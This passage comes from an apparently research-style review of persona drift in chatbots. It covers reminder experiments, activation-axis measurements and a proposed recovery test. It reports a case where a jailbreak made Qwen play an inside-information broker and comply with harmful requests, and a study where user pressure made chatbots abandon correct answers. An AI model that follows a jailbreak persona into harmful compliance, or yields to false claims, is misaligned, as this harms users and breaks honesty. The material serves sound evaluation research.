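These rates overstate how much the chatbot's own past matters. Simhi and colleagues arranged the questions so that neighbours were similar, and similar questions get similar answers even from a chatbot with no memory. When the questions came in random order, the carry-over mostly disappeared. The team also tested Llama 3.1 8B by comparing its answers to the same question after different earlier replies. If history had no influence, the two percentages would add up to 100. The rates above add up to 157, but in this test the sum for refusals was only 117 on one dataset and 105 on another.

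*Drift No More?* offers some evidence that drift levels off. In its experiments, chatbots played customers with a goal, and drift was the gap between their predictions and those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model. The gap stayed within a limited range throughout the conversation. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the estimated level at which drift settled for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6, although drift resumed in some cases.

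The paper's evidence for a restoring force is that large gaps tended to shrink at the next turn. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an unusually large gap would usually be followed by a smaller one even if each turn's gap were an independent random draw around a constant. The finding that the gap stays bounded doesn't depend on this evidence.

### Reminding a drifting model of its persona

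When developers give a chatbot a character other than the Assistant, the drift usually runs the other way, toward the chatbot's default behavior. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that over dialogues of about 100 rounds, patterns typical of an assigned persona became rarer and those typical of the chatbot without one became more common. This is hard to explain with a fixed mixture. If the instructions put nearly all the weight on a character, the character's own replies should add evidence for it, and its average weight shouldn't fall.

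In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) measured this fading and tried to stop it. Four chatbots, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD symptoms telling a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, four models rated the latest exchange on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. Without any reminder, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

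If the default persona scored zero, a constant 19% chance of dropping the student persona in each four-turn stretch would produce this fall in score. But the score could also fall if the model kept the student persona throughout, mentioned most of the symptoms early and then ran out of new things to say about them. The martingale argument doesn't strictly apply, because another model, playing the friend, wrote half of the text.

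Some reminders came on a fixed schedule, after turns 8, 16 and 24, while others came only when the score had moved too far from its starting level. These reminders were either the full description of the student or two sentences telling the chatbot to remember it. A further version, also used only when the score had drifted, was an instruction written by another model about the particular symptoms that had faded.

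| Reminder | Loss per four turns after turn 8 | Reduction in the rate of loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.39 points | – |
| Two-sentence reminder | 1.74 to 1.86 points | 22% to 27% |
| Full description again | 1.47 to 1.56 points | 35% to 38% |
| Tailored instruction | 0.32 points | 87% |

No reminder stopped the decline completely. Triggering reminders by drift slowed the loss by 0.11 points per four turns, but this was not a reliable difference overall (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.29). The content of the reminders mattered more. The success of the tailored instructions is less certain because the instruction writer used the same scale that measured the result to decide what to correct.

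This is only a partial test of whether the order of evidence matters. Leins and colleagues compared reminders given on a fixed schedule with reminders given in response to a trigger, but did not test the same reminder early in some conversations and late in others. They also removed each reminder from the chatbot's context after a single reply. Scores in the fixed-schedule conversations followed a sawtooth pattern. They changed by −0.55 points on average across a stretch with a short reminder and by +0.82 with a full description, but fell by about 5 points in stretches without either.

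A persona that can change would produce this sawtooth, but so would a fixed mixture, because deleting a reminder also deletes its evidence and leaves only the in-character reply it prompted. To test whether the order of evidence matters, one would keep the same reminder in the transcript and vary its position, which shouldn't affect a fixed mixture's behavior.

### Why movement along the axis doesn't settle the question

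Shai and colleagues showed that activations can represent a belief about a hidden state. Such a belief can change while the state stays the same, so a falling curve on the Assistant Axis does not necessarily mean that the persona is changing.

In the help desk example, Vera is at +1 on an axis and Max is at −1. The network's position is the average of the two, weighted by the probability it assigns to each having written the latest sentence. The table compares a fixed writer with one who can switch at rates of λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1. As before, each sentence is 20 times more likely under one clerk than under the other.

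| Text so far | Position, fixed writer | Position, writer who can switch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 rude sentence | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 rude | −0.60 | −0.58 |
| 3 rude | −0.98 | −0.96 |
| 3 rude, then 1 patient | −0.60 | 0.45 |
| 3 rude, then 2 patient | 0.66 | 0.97 |

On the way down, no realistic measurement could tell the two apart. Only the return journey is different.

The shape of the decline doesn't help much either in determining whether the persona changed. Lu and colleagues' curves average over 100 conversations, and an average can decline smoothly even if each conversation jumps. If every conversation had a 10% chance per turn of dropping from +1 to −1 for good, the average would fall smoothly to about −0.59 after 15 turns. Finding sudden jumps in individual conversations wouldn't prove that the persona had changed, because one telling sentence can also suddenly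 shift a belief about a fixed persona.

Factors other than persona also move activations along such an axis. The leading directions among the roles account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies, and Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that internal features associated with storytelling push activations away from the Assistant along a similar axis, including features that are not active in role-play. A chatbot's activations may therefore move along the axis when it begins to narrate, even if it doesn't take on another character.

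### The recovery test

An experiment based on the table would let a conversation drift, return it to neutral topics, and count how many turns the chatbot needs to recover, for drifts of different lengths. In the help desk example, if 3, 6, 12 or 24 rude sentences come first and the writer is fixed, it takes 2, 5, 11 or 23 patient sentences before Vera is again the more likely author. With the switching rates above, one patient sentence is enough every time. A recovery time that grows with the length of the drift would fit the fixed mixture, or a persona that can turn bad but never turn back. A recovery time that stays the same would count against both.

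The test would still work with discounting. If both kinds of evidence are discounted equally, recovering from a long drift still takes a long time, and if earlier text counts for more, it takes even longer.

The closest result so far for a persona is a single conversation that Lu and colleagues ran with Qwen. An opening jailbreak told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its position moved far from the Assistant. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, while practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved it back. After enough practical questions, it returned to the Assistant's range and refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated attempts, where before it had consistently complied. The jailbreak was still in the context, so either its influence had faded or the later text had outweighed it, but one conversation with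 one length of drift isn't enough to tell which.

Ding and colleagues came closer to the predicted quick recovery. They interrupted long coding sessions with a short exchange that reminded the chatbot of its identity and gave an example of the expected style of answer. This restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they measured, even after thousands of steps. But results with placebo versions suggested that the exchange reset style in general, so the reminder of identity may have had little to do with the effect.

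A study of factual answers suggests the opposite. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had simulated users insist on a wrong answer and then withdraw it, and compared each chatbot's final answer with its answer without any pressure. The study tested seven open chatbots on two sets of questions, making 14 combinations. Retractions, instructions to ignore the earlier claims and requests to check the answer restored normal behaviour in only two or three of the 14. Deleting the whole exchange restored it in all 14. In tests on five of the worst cases, deleting part of the pressure helped in proportion to the amount deleted, but the chatbots recovered fully only when all of it was gone.

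If the persona is a fixed latent variable, old text should keep influencing the model in this way, and strong opposing evidence should be able to outweigh it. Trusted evidence for the right answer did raise accuracy from 37% to 93%, even with the pressure still in place. However, believing a user's false claim differs from taking on a persona, and the chatbots were small.

A proper recovery test needs to pair every drifted conversation with an equally long one that never drifted, as in Shnaidman's design, because length alone changes behaviour. Researchers should ask their questions in a copy of the conversation that they then discard, as Ding and colleagues did. They should ask the same question at every point instead of scoring the neutral replies, because a reply about spreadsheets will look like the Assistant's whichever persona writes it. The whole test has to fit within the context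 window, or researchers could mistake forgetting for a change of persona.

Tests of recovery should measure what the chatbot does as well as how it talks. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) makes this distinction for AI agents that lose the instructions defining their persona while the conversation still describes that persona. It tests whether an agent that seems to have recovered in conversation also acts in character again. An equivalent test for the Assistant would follow each neutral stretch with a harmful request and check whether it refuses.
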